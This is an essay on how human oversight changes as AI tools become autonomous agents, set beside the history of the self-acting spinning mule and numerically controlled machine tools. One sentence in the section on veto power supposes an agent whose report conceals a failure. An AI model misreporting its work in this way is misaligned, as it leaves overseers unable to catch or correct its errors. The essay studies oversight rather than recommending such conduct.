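# When AI tools become agents: what happens to the human operator's oversight

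## What changes when a tool starts to act by itself?

Human oversight of automation is the work of watching a machine that runs by itself, checking what it produces, correcting it, and stopping it when it goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied this work for decades in factories, chemical plants and aircraft. The same questions now come up for AI systems that write code and operate other programs with little guidance. Automation rarely removes the person altogether. Someone, called the operator, still starts the machine and answers for the result. But automation changes how the operator spends the day and how much they can still do about a mistake.

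A sewing needle is a hand tool. The hand supplies both the force and the direction, and when the hand stops, the needle stops. An electric sewing machine takes over the force, but a person still steers the cloth and works the pedal, so the seam goes where somebody is steering it at that moment. An automatic washing machine is a self-acting machine, meaning that it carries out its whole working cycle without a person guiding each motion. The person loads it, picks a programme and leaves the room. (The phrase "self-acting" is an old one, familiar from the self-acting spinning mule of the nineteenth-century cotton mills.)

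These machines differ in who guides the work from one moment to the next, not in how much power they have. A wind-up music box has hardly any power but plays by itself, while an excavator has a great deal and digs only when a driver works the levers. The difference affects when a person notices a mistake. Someone at a sewing machine sees a crooked seam while making it, but someone who leaves a red sock in the washing machine with white shirts finds out an hour later.

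Programming tools went through similar steps in a few years. Code completion proposes the next few words or lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. A chat assistant can return a whole file in response to a request, but the programmer still has to paste it in, run it and check whether it works. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and takes the actions itself. If the goal is to stop a shop's checkout page from crashing, the agent searches the code, plans a fix, edits the files, runs the tests, and tries again when they fail.

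The same language model can power a chat assistant or an agent. The agent adds a "scaffold", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes as the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop. In this loop, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Without the scaffold, the command is only text until a person acts on it. This is probably why *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Osmani (2026), puts completion and chat together at the lowest of six autonomy levels. In both, the person decides whether to use what the model suggests.

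AI systems have become harder to check as they have developed from predictive tools into agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts with older systems that produced a single prediction or risk score, which gave the overseer one thing to verify. A chatbot's long answer often has no single correct version to compare it with. An agent also produces intermediate steps, faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The person who is supposed to review them is usually also trying to get the job done.

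### Oversight and veto power

Oversight means watching, checking, correcting or stopping what a machine does, during the work or after it. With an AI agent it takes three practical forms:

- The operator approves each action. The agent halts at an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action such as running a command, and waits for an answer.
- The operator lets the agent run and watches, with some way to interrupt.
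- The operator comes back when the work is finished and checks it.

Requiring approval lets the operator stop a bad command before it runs, but someone has to be there to answer. Watching the agent frees the operator from answering, but it only helps if the operator notices trouble and reacts in time. Checking afterwards takes the least time while the agent works, and it's fine as long as the operator can undo mistakes. In programming, an agent can edit a separate copy of the code, and nothing reaches the live product until someone merges that copy, so the operator can review the work after it's done but before it takes effect. But the operator can't take back an email once the agent has sent it to a customer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents need supervision while they run, for roughly these reasons: some of their actions are harmful or irreversible, and reviewing outputs alone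 doesn't reliably catch their errors.

Veto power is the practical ability to stop or refuse an action before it takes effect. It requires time, information, authority and a working control, and an operator who lacks any one of these doesn't have it. Suppose someone notices a red sock among white shirts in a washing machine a minute after the wash begins. They know what is about to happen, but the door stays locked while there is water in the drum, and the dye may stain the shirts before the machine has drained.

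An expert programmer can keep their skill and attention and lose only the ability to veto an agent's actions. This happens when the programmer reads the agent's log line by line but sees the command that deleted a database just after it ran. It can also happen when there is no hurry, if the programmer's employer has told staff not to halt the agent or if the agent's report conceals the failure.

An operator can stop paying attention while still having the knowledge to judge an action and the means to stop it. An experienced programmer who has approved forty harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it. Both Mitchell and colleagues and Osmani call this approval fatigue, which Osmani attributes to all approvals coming to feel alike, whatever they are for.

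Skill can be missing on its own, too. Mitchell and colleagues give the case of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a developer can read every line and refuse any of them, and still have little idea which ones to refuse. (Here the developer never had the skill. An operator who had it and let it rust is in the same position.)

These three problems need different remedies. Practice won't help an operator who has no way to intervene, and one who has stopped reading the tool's output won't know when to use a better stop button. But the problems aren't fully independent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

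### Levels of automation

Engineers have a standard way to describe how much of a job a machine has taken over, which comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviews how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. No robot of the time could do one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so designers had to decide how to split the work between a person and a computer. The report sets out ten possible splits. The version below follows the simpler restatement that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

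| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
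| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The important steps for oversight are in the middle of the scale. At level 5, the system does nothing if the operator doesn't respond, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects. From level 7 upward, the operator can no longer object in advance, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards.

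A single rating of how automated a machine is doesn't show which functions it performs. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information on its own but leaves deciding and acting to whoever hears it, while the motor on a garage door lifts it but decides nothing. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rated four functions separately, each from low to high: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They aimed to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do and can add new coordination work.

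Take the agent with the crashing checkout page, under two permission settings. Under one, it must ask before each edit or command. Under the other, auto-approve, it acts without asking about each action. A reasonable placement looks like this:

| Function | Asks before each edit or command | Auto-approve |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the agent finds and reads the files | High |
| Analysing | High: the agent works out the likely cause | High |
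| Deciding | Middle: the agent proposes, the operator approves (level 5) | High: the agent picks a fix and reports it later (level 7 or 8) |
| Acting | High, once the operator has approved | High |

Auto-approve belongs above level 6, even though the operator can usually interrupt, because level 6 includes a pause in which to object and an agent on auto-approve doesn't pause. It is at level 7 if the agent reports what it did, and at level 8 if the operator has to search the log to find out.

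Changing the setting greatly changes the deciding row but barely affects the others. So even on the cautious setting, the operator is judging a proposal based on files the agent selected and a diagnosis the agent made. The operator has the time, authority and control needed to veto the proposal, but has less information unless they read the code independently, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

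The deciding row could be split into planning and execution. Osmani cites Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, which analyzed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made around 70% of the planning decisions, while the agent did around 80% of the execution.

The two settings roughly match Osmani's Level 1, "supervised action", and Level 2, in which the operator hands over a bounded task and stays near enough to interrupt. Osmani's impression as a practitioner, not based on a count, is that most people default to the first and that software engineering centres on the second. Osmani's levels also account for how many agents are running, which the 1978 scale leaves out. At the highest level, a manager agent hands out work to other agents and calls in a person only for exceptions. Even if each of those agents had only a modest level of automation,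 one operator would be unable to follow them all.

### How much work people can hand over

The usual yardstick for how large a task an agent can take on is METR's time horizon. It measures tasks by human working time: how long a skilled person needs to do them. METR pays specialists to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can, has agents attempt the same tasks (six runs each), and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

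$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks. That doesn't make every such task a coin flip. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

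*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was around 50 minutes. That increase is five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months, which is close to the report's rate given that the task sets differ.

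The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour figure. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same were true of the new tasks, the 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. It may well be, since most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. (Faisal's own figure, relayed from The Information, is about a work week.) Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier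 for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizon also depends strongly on the kind of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and estimated one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. METR's software tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate horizons on real tasks of 16 minutes and nine minutes respectively. This account is second-hand, and the figures use a stricter standard of 80% success, but Naam's comparable extrapolations from METR's chart were still 33 to 41 times higher. The 27-hour figure is therefore best read as what an agent can manage on well-specified,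 checkable work, and it is a poor guide to how much people delegate.

These hours measure how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR. At five times human speed, an agent would get through 27 hours of work in under five and a half hours. An operator who leaves an agent alone for an afternoon could come back to more than three working days' worth of changes, with perhaps even odds that the task has failed. METR can check this with its scoring software, but an operator without an equally good test has to read the changes.

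## What did the self-acting spinning mule take from the spinner, and what did it leave?

Cotton spinning moved from guided to self-acting machines in the 1830s, so historians can trace what happened to the operators over several generations. Until then the mule, Britain's main cotton-spinning machine, needed a skilled adult to wind every length of yarn by hand. The self-acting mule wound it automatically. Mill owners hoped this would let them do without skilled spinners, but the spinner stayed on as a "minder", who adjusted the machine, directed a small team of helpers and stopped the work when something went wrong. Men still held this job, at relatively high pay, when the First World War began.

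### One cycle of the mule

A mule makes yarn from roving, a loose rope of cotton fibres. It has to draw the roving out thinner, twist it so that the fibres grip each other, and wind the yarn onto a spindle. It does this about five feet at a time, with hundreds of spindles working in parallel on a long wheeled carriage. The Manchester engineer Joseph Nasmith, in *Modern Cotton Spinning Machinery, Its Principles and Construction* (1890), divides the cycle into five stages:

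1. **Drawing and twisting.** Rollers feed out the roving while the carriage runs out from them, usually by 63 inches, and the spinning spindles put in the twist. The carriage moves slightly faster than the rollers feed, which stretches the yarn a little.
2. **Stopping.** The rollers, carriage and spindles all come to rest.
3. **Backing-off.** Two or three turns of yarn are still coiled around the bare tip of each spindle. The spindles turn backwards for a moment to free them. A wire called the faller presses down on the yarn, and a second wire, the counter-faller, rises underneath to take up the slack.
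4. **Winding on.** The carriage runs back in and the spindles turn forwards, winding the 63 inches of yarn onto a package called a cop. The faller wire guides where it goes.
5. **Return to the start.** The wires move clear of the yarn, the rollers start again, and the carriage sets off on its next outward run.

Late nineteenth-century mules went through this cycle about four times a minute.

Winding on was the hardest stage to get right. A cop is a cylinder with conical ends, and the mule builds it from cone-shaped layers, one per cycle. As the carriage comes in, it frees yarn at the speed it is travelling, and the spindle has to take up exactly that much. If the carriage moves at speed $v$ and the cop has diameter $d$ where the wire is guiding the yarn, the spindle must turn at a rate of

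$$n = \frac{v}{\pi d}$$

Everything on the right-hand side varies except $\pi$. The carriage has to start and stop gently, so $v$ changes. The diameter changes within each run because the wire drops quickly to the wide base of the cone, then climbs slowly to its narrow tip. It also changes from one run to the next as the base gets wider. Nasmith calculates that 63 inches of yarn takes about 64 turns on a bare spindle 5/16 of an inch thick. On a surface three-quarters of an inch across, it would take about 27.

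If the spindles turned too fast, the yarn tightened and could break, and if they turned too slowly, it went slack and kinked. A loosely wound tip was a kind of silent defect, an error that gave no outward sign until the next process, when somebody unwound the cop and several coils came off in a tangle.

### What the spinner did by hand

The earliest mules, from around 1780, had 20 to 30 spindles, and the spinner supplied all the power. Tertzakian (2024), in *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labour in Mule Spinning*, dates the first water-assisted mule to 1790 and the first steam-assisted one to 1795. Water and steam mostly helped with the carriage's outward run. The spinner still had to back off the spindles, push the carriage in, and wind the yarn.

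To wind the thread, the spinner moved the faller wire and turned the spindles with a hand-driven flywheel, adjusting the speed to suit the shape of the cop. One wheel drove all the spindles, so a misjudged speed spoiled the winding on every thread. The power-assisted mule therefore relieved the spinner of some of the heavy work, but the most delicate part was still done by hand.

### How Roberts mechanised the winding

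Several inventors had tried to automate the whole cycle before Richard Roberts, a Welsh engineer in Manchester, patented a self-acting mule in 1825. The *Richard Roberts* entry in Grace's Guide reprints a newspaper report from that November, whose writer had watched a 120-spindle version at work and announced its "complete success". The machine had spun 19 lengths in a row without breaking a thread, and could generally run for half an hour without a break during winding.

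But the 1825 machine failed in practice. The successful demonstration had used a single new machine, with its inventor close by. Roberts patented an improved version in 1830, after development work that cost £12,000. By 1839 the makers, Sharp, Roberts and Co., had recovered only £7,000 of this in profits.

The working self-actor replaced the spinner's hands with three linked mechanisms. One reversed the spindles for backing-off and moved the two wires into place. Another, the shaper, guided the faller wire during winding. In Nasmith's later version, a lever connected to the wire travels along a sloping rail as the carriage runs in, so the shape of the rail controls how the wire rises and falls. The rail rests on inclined plates, which a screw shifts slightly as the work goes on, so that the wire starts a little higher on the spindle and the cop grows upwards.

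The third mechanism, the quadrant, controlled the speed of the spindles. It was an arm on the mule's fixed frame that swung through about a quarter of a circle. A chain ran from a nut on the arm to a drum on the carriage. When the carriage ran in, it pulled away from the arm, and the chain unwound from the drum, which turned the spindles.

If the arm stood still, the spindles would make the same number of turns for every inch of carriage travel. But the arm swings in the same direction as the carriage, so less chain comes off the drum. In Nasmith's example, a carriage movement that would have unwound 7 inches of chain unwinds only 4 if the nut moves forward by 3. More generally, suppose the carriage has moved in by $x$, and the arm, which started upright, has swung through an angle $\varphi$ with the nut at distance $r$ from the pivot. Ignoring the slope of the chain, the length unwound is

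$$c = x - r\sin\varphi$$

Early in the swing, the nut moves almost horizontally and holds back a good deal of chain. By the end it moves almost straight down and holds back hardly any, so the spindles speed up towards the end of the run, just as the yarn reaches the narrow tip of the cop.

The size of this effect depends on the position of the nut. When the nut is close to the pivot, it barely moves and the spindles turn almost evenly, which suits a bare spindle. If the nut is 20 inches from the pivot, and the arm swings in step with a carriage that runs 63 inches, the spindles make about half as many turns per inch at the start of the run as at the end. The quadrant could therefore wind both a bare spindle and a full-width cop, as long as something moved the nut outwards at the right rate as the cop widened.

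### What stayed with the minder

On the earlier self-acting mules, that "something" was apparently the minder, who turned a screw in the quadrant arm. The evidence is indirect. It comes from a US patent, *Improvement in self-acting mules for spinning* (Sutherland, 1871), in which an American inventor describes a mechanism to replace this work by moving the nut automatically. For one fine yarn, the carriage made 1,320 inward runs while the base of the cop was forming. Ideally, the screw would make one and a half turns on the first run and 1/120 of a turn on the last, with steadily smaller turns in between.

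Sutherland thought no human operator could do this. He was probably right about the exact series, but he was promoting a substitute, and mills had been selling yarn from self-acting mules for some forty years. Minders presumably moved the nut every so often, when the yarn looked too tight, and accepted less regular cops.

By 1890 Nasmith describes an automatic "governing" motion as an ordinary part of the mule. It works from the tension of the yarn itself:

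- As the cop widens, the old spindle speed becomes too fast and the yarn tightens.
- The tight threads press the counter-faller down, and this drops a catch into a toothed pulley.
- The moving carriage then drags a band that turns the quadrant screw, and the nut moves outwards.
- The spindles slow down, the threads slacken, and the catch lifts out again.

Together, the two sources suggest that the machine took over this adjustment from the minder during the 1870s and 1880s. The dating is loose because a Massachusetts patent and a Manchester textbook can show what engineers were able to build, but are little evidence of how many mills had bought it.

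| Task | Power-assisted mule | Early self-acting mule | Self-acting mule in 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisting the yarn | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Backing-off | Spinner | Machine | Machine |
| Running the carriage in | Spinner | Machine | Machine |
| Guiding the yarn and varying spindle speed | Spinner | Machine | Machine |
| Moving the quadrant nut as the cop widens | No quadrant | Minder | Machine |
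| Resetting the mule for new cops | Spinner | Minder | Minder |
| Joining broken threads | Spinner and helpers | Minder and helpers | Minder and helpers |

Even in 1890, whenever a set of cops was finished, the minder had to wind the nut back to the bottom of the quadrant by hand and return the shaper's plates to their starting position. The mule also needed a lot of tuning. Changes in the air altered the tension of the cotton bands that drove the spindles, and a slack band left the yarn with too little twist. Nasmith thought that only long practice taught someone to join these bands properly. Minders adjusted their own machines so much that each mule worked a little differently from the next.

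The minder also directed the piecers, usually two boys or young men who joined broken threads. A typical mule of the 1920s, with about 1,200 spindles, had five or six breakages a minute. The piecers leaned over the moving carriage to mend them, which they could do only during the first part of its outward run. Mills therefore set mules in facing pairs, with one carriage coming out as the other went in, so the team could deal with each in turn.

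Such a pair produced far more yarn than anyone could inspect. Nasmith's output figures for one group of 74 mules imply about 2,000 to 2,500 spindles per pair. The most productive pair spun 77,250 hanks of 840 yards, or nearly 37,000 miles of yarn, in a working week of 56½ hours. The minder had to judge the work from signs such as breakages, tension and the feel of a cop.

But the minder kept the power to stop the machine. Nasmith mentions a floor pedal that halted the carriage during its outward run, when the piecers had their hands among the threads. In terms of veto power, the minder had a working control and the authority to use it, and could see a broken thread or a boy in the wrong place, but had less time. A cycle lasted about 15 seconds, so the minder had to be near the pedal and paying attention to stop the mule before it injured someone.

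Cleaning also depended on this control. The minder stopped the mule with the carriage out and raised his hands, and the two piecers ran bent double beneath the sheet of yarn to wipe away loose fibre. They then went to agreed places where he could see them both before he restarted the mule.

The new mechanisms could also make a minder's mistake more damaging. Nasmith explains that on one design, minders sometimes moved the carriage while cleaning and changed the setting of one part without releasing a lock. When they restarted the mule, two sets of gears acted on the carriage in opposite directions, and parts broke. The makers, John Hetherington and Sons, added a lever that released the lock automatically.

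### Ure's forecast and what happened

Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor and an enthusiast for the factory system, expected the skilled spinner to disappear. Ure, in *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* (1835), forecast that "mere overlookers of machines" would eventually replace skilled labour. For the self-acting mule he was more specific: it would lead mills to discharge most of their male spinners and keep adolescents and children. He cited a mill owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week by dispensing with nearly forty men, each earning about 25 shillings. (The sum is right, since forty times 25 shillings is £50.)

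Not all employers planned to use children, though. In 1836 a Preston newspaper, which Grace's Guide also reprints, reported that local masters were considering self-acting mules so they could hire adults, such as handloom weavers, as piecers and attendants. A recent Factory Act had restricted the employment of younger workers. The weavers would have earned more than they did at the loom.

Karl Marx placed the spinner's change of role earlier than Ure did. *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* argues that the decisive moment came when a machine first took over twisting the thread, even if a person still turned the wheel. From then on the worker powered, supervised and corrected the machine, for instance by rejoining broken threads. For Marx, the self-actor completed a change that had begun with hand-powered machines. This account fits piecing well but winding badly, because the quality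 of a cop depended on the spinner's dexterity until Roberts mechanised winding.

Ure was right that the minder's job would be mostly watching, but wrong about who would do it. The men kept the job, with much more machinery to look after. Mules had 400 to 500 spindles in the mid-1830s and over 1,200 by 1890, and Nasmith says that a long mule of 1890 needed fewer people than a mule less than half its size had needed before. Over the same period, the gap between the prices of raw cotton and medium-coarse yarn fell from 5.6 pence a pound to just over 2 pence. Nasmith insists that this saving didn't come from lower wages.

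Minders were well paid compared with their helpers. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick, 1981) compares hourly earnings in Oldham, near Manchester, and in Massachusetts in 1891 and 1897. Its percentages imply that an Oldham minder earned about 2.1 times as much as a big piecer, the senior helper on the same pair of mules.

Mills first used the self-actor for coarse yarn, and some kept the older hand-guided mules for the very finest counts into the 1890s. A yarn's "count" is the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound, so a higher count means a thinner thread. The newspaper writer of 1825 had thought Roberts's even winding would suit fine yarn especially well, and might produce thread finer than any hand spinner could.

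Nasmith's account suggests why. Fine yarn breaks easily, and the extra stretching and twisting it needs at the end of the outward run tighten it so much that it will snap unless the rollers let out a little more. Even the governing motion could be too rough, since it corrected the speed only after the yarn had become tight. Engineers eventually dealt with these problems by adding more mechanisms, and by 1890 Richard Threlfall of Bolton was building a self-acting mule for the highest counts.

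### Why men kept the job

The self-acting mule removed the need for strength, which should have made it easier to hire women. Tertzakian uses 845 records of spinners who worked at home for the manufacturer Samuel Oldknow between 1788 and 1792 to explain how men came to dominate mule spinning. Men and women often earned the same rate for the same yarn. But the finest yarn earned the highest rates and was best spun on longer mules, which took more upper-body strength to operate by hand. Men came to monopolise fine spinning. Mule spinning was already becoming a male job before it moved into factories, and well before Roberts's self-acting mule.

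It is less clear why mule spinning stayed male after strength stopped mattering. Tertzakian lists three explanations from a long debate between William Lazonick, Mary Freifeld and Michael Huberman: male unions kept others out, men were more effective as supervisors, and the existing organisation of work was too costly to change.

Lazonick stresses that the minder led a team. A mill that got rid of its minders would have needed somebody else to keep the piecers working, and the methods were often harsh. Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, cites a survey of 19 Manchester fine-spinning firms, published in 1842, in which an average of 48% of spinners physically punished their piecers. Huberman also finds that the real wages of overlookers, the obvious replacements, rose during the period, and takes this as a sign that they were scarce.

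The unions are a weaker explanation for the early years. Huberman notes that the historians Sidney and Beatrice Webb thought spinners' unions before 1850 were impermanent and had limited influence on wages, although more recent historians see more continuity. The case is better for the later decades. Lazonick refers to repeated, unsuccessful attempts by employers and some piecers to break up the minder-piecer system.

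Freifeld (1986), in *Technological change and the 'self-acting' mule*, puts more weight on the skill that the machine still required. According to Huberman's summary, she argues that women failed to pass spinning skills from one generation to the next, so few were ready to take over when the self-actor arrived. The quadrant nut is evidence that the machine still required skill, since setting it badly affected every cop on the mule. But if this skill had been the men's main protection, their position should have weakened once the governing motion moved the nut automatically, and in the 1890s they still earned twice as much as a big piecer.

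Huberman's evidence comes from the record books of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester spinning firm, between 1810 and 1840. The spinners there controlled how the work was organised and wouldn't produce more unless they shared in the gains. The firm had to agree to stable piece rates, which employers and spinners across Manchester wrote into a common price list in 1829. Replacing the spinners would have meant giving up an arrangement acceptable to both sides. But M'Connel and Kennedy spun fine yarn and adopted self-actors late, so its records are better evidence of how these arrangements formed than of how they survived the new machine.

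These explanations probably matter at different times. In the 1830s and 1840s a mill needed someone who could set the quadrant and manage the piecers, and the existing spinners could do both. By the 1890s the machine did more of the setting, and a big piecer who had spent years beside the minder must have learned much of the rest. Skill alone can't easily explain why he earned half as much as the minder, or why employers who wanted to change the system failed. By then the organisation of the job and the union defending it look more important. This is an inference from the timing, and it would be stronger with evidence on what happened to minders' pay in mills that adopted the governing motion early.

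### The ring frame

The ring frame finally let employers use cheaper labour by removing the winding problem. It has no carriage and spins continuously. Each spindle stands inside a metal ring, and the yarn passes through the traveller, a small C-shaped clip on the ring. The spindle pulls the yarn, which drags the traveller around the ring, so the thread twists and winds at the same time.

The traveller always lags slightly behind the spindle, and this lag winds on the yarn. If the rollers deliver yarn at speed $v$ onto a package of diameter $d$, the lag has to be

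$$n_{\text{spindle}} - n_{\text{traveller}} = \frac{v}{\pi d}$$

The hand spinner had to judge this same quantity, and the quadrant had to reproduce it. On a ring frame, nobody has to reset it between layers, because the yarn drags the traveller at whatever speed makes the two sides equal. The frame has no backing-off step and no quadrant nut to move. A cam raises and lowers the rings to spread the yarn along the package.

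American inventors patented the ring in 1828 and the traveller in 1829, but British mills showed little interest until the late 1860s. Leunig (2000), in *New Answers to Old Questions*, reports that a ring spindle produced as much per hour as 1.45 mule spindles. Relatively low-paid women tended the rings, while relatively well-paid men ran the mules. Lancashire employers were evidently able to hire women as spinners when the machine and the organisation around it allowed. Ure had already noted that women and girls aged sixteen and over did all the spinning in most mills that used the throstle, an earlier continuous machine.

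Lancashire still adopted rings slowly. In Oldham, mules made up 75% of the capacity that mills added in the decade before the First World War. Leunig gives little weight to union resistance as an explanation. Rings treated the cotton more roughly, and British mills rarely used them for counts above 40. Rings also wound yarn onto wooden bobbins that weighed twice as much as the yarn, which made the yarn expensive to send to a distant weaver. Leunig concludes that demand mattered most, because Lancashire sold a lot of fine yarn and a lot of yarn for export, and the mule suited both better. Some mills were still spinning fine cotton on mules in the early 1980s.

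## Did machines remove the operator's control, or did owners and engineers choose to?

Cotton mills kept their mule minders as much because of unions and pay as because of the mule itself, so it is hard to separate the machine's effect on the operator's control from the employers' decisions. Metalworking allows a better comparison, because engineers in the late 1940s had two ways to automate a machine tool. One relied on the machinist's skill, while the other moved the skilled work to an office. Industry chose the second.

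In *Forces of Production*, a history of these tools first published in 1984, Noble (2011) argues from this case that technology never forces an outcome, and that people with power choose from the possibilities it opens up. He set out much of the evidence in an earlier essay, *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979).

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to shape. On a conventional one, the machinist guides the cut with cranks and levers and judges it by eye, ear and touch. The machinist also sets the speed (how fast the tool or workpiece turns) and the feed (how fast the tool advances through the metal).

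Factories already had automatic machines for mass production, but each could make only one thing. Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), cites an estimate that three-quarters of American metalworking production came in batches of fifty or fewer. For these small batches, engineers needed a machine that could complete one job automatically and then switch to another. Storing the machine's movements on tape would make this possible, if engineers could get the right movements onto the tape.

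General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the ordinary way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat those movements and produce identical parts. The machinist could correct mistakes while recording.

Numerical control started from the engineering drawing instead. John Parsons, a Michigan subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated a milling machine that used it in 1952. A programmer describes the part mathematically, works out the cutter's path, and breaks it into coded instructions.

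This takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose the machine moves only in straight lines, and it has to cut a circle of radius $r$ without straying more than $e$ from the true curve. The number of moves it needs is

$$n = \frac{\pi}{\arccos(1 - e/r)}$$

Cutting a circle with a two-inch radius to within a thousandth of an inch requires calculating about 100 straight moves. Aircraft parts are harder because they curve in several directions at once, and the cutter may have to move along five axes. Record-playback avoids these calculations, but someone must first be able to make the part by hand.

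### Why numerical control won

Part of the explanation is technical. The air force wanted complex parts in materials that were difficult to machine, and Noble accepts that neither record-playback nor manual methods could do the four- and five-axis work. Numerical control was also expected to save more on labour and on the templates and fixtures that shops had to make and store for each job.

Public money mattered at least as much. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953 only one machine-tool builder was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955, supporters of the technology persuaded the air force to change its specifications for stockpiled machine tools from tracer-controlled machines, which copied a template, to numerically controlled ones. The only complete numerically controlled machine at the time was in the MIT laboratory.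 The air force then paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, including installation and maintenance.

Because the air force was paying, machine builders competed on performance and had little reason to make anything cheap. The air force also pushed the industry to adopt a single programming language, APT, which could handle five-axis machines but needed a large computer and skilled programmers. Noble argues that, for a decade, this held back simpler languages that small shops might have been able to use.

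None of this fully explains why record-playback also disappeared from ordinary work. Like numerical control, it could reproduce parts to within a thousandth of an inch. But when General Electric demonstrated it, potential customers were unenthusiastic, and one asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of feeds, speeds, the number of cuts and output, while numerical control gave that control to management. General Electric's popular tape control could still record and play back, but the company soon stopped mentioning the feature in its manuals.

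Managers cared about feeds and speeds because machinists used them to limit output, a practice known as pacing. A machinist who finished a job too quickly might see the piece rate cut. Brecher (1978), in *Uncovering the Hidden History of the American Workplace*, distinguishes between "control" as the power to make people act as you wish and "control" as close supervision of the details of their work. A nineteenth-century employer could have that power while leaving the details to a craftsman. Machine-shop managers wanted to decide the details because they hoped it would give them power over output.

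The managers' words are good evidence of what they wanted, but weaker evidence that their wishes decided the outcome. Noble collected several of these remarks in interviews long after the event, and says he stresses control because other accounts leave it out. He also lacked important air force records, which had been destroyed before he began. In the aircraft industry, the subsidy and the five-axis parts could probably have decided the outcome on their own. The wish for control explains more in the case of simple parts, which a machinist could have recorded or programmed at the machine.

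A 1968 British study cited by Noble offers a little evidence of what the alternative would have meant for operators. Machinists kept both their usual pay and control of the whole machining process only in shops that used record-playback or plugboards, which the operator set at the machine. But the study found just six record-playback machines, all used for boring holes.

### Who could change the program

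The programmer was supposed to choose the feeds and speeds, and the operator to load the metal and press start. But castings were uneven, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so someone at the machine had to keep making corrections. The machines therefore had override dials, which let the operator run the cut faster or slower than the tape specified.

Operators could also use the same dials to pace their work. Noble found that many shops had the feed dial set at a uniform 70 or 80 percent. Some managers responded by programming the machine at 130 percent of the feed they wanted, so that with the dial at 70 percent it ran at 91 percent of the intended rate ($0.7 \times 1.3 = 0.91$). Other managers locked the dials, which also prevented operators from making corrections that the parts needed. An operator in such a shop might see a tool wearing down and know how to respond, but have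 no working control to do so.

Managers had also hoped to set pay rates by the running time of the tape. This failed too, because the running time didn't include the time operators spent on corrections. Disputes over pay rates for the new machines led to strikes, one of which closed General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month in the winter of 1965.

Later machines had a small computer attached (computer numerical control), so a person standing at the machine could edit the program. Whether operators were allowed to was another matter. In the late 1970s Noble compared the Lynn plant with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many employees, similar products and the same types of machine:

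| | Lynn | Kongsberg |
|---|---|---|
| Who edits programs | Supervisors and programmers | Operators, routinely |
| Controls at the machine | Often locked | Open to the operator |
| When an operator finds a fault | Someone else has to correct the program | The operator corrects it, and a programmer approves the new version before it goes into the library |
| Operators' training in programming | Programmers say they lack it | All of them have it |

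At Lynn, a programming fault on the evening or night shift could stop a machine until morning, because the programmers had gone home. At Kongsberg, a programmer told Noble that he didn't mind operators changing his work, since they had to make the part and knew the machine best.

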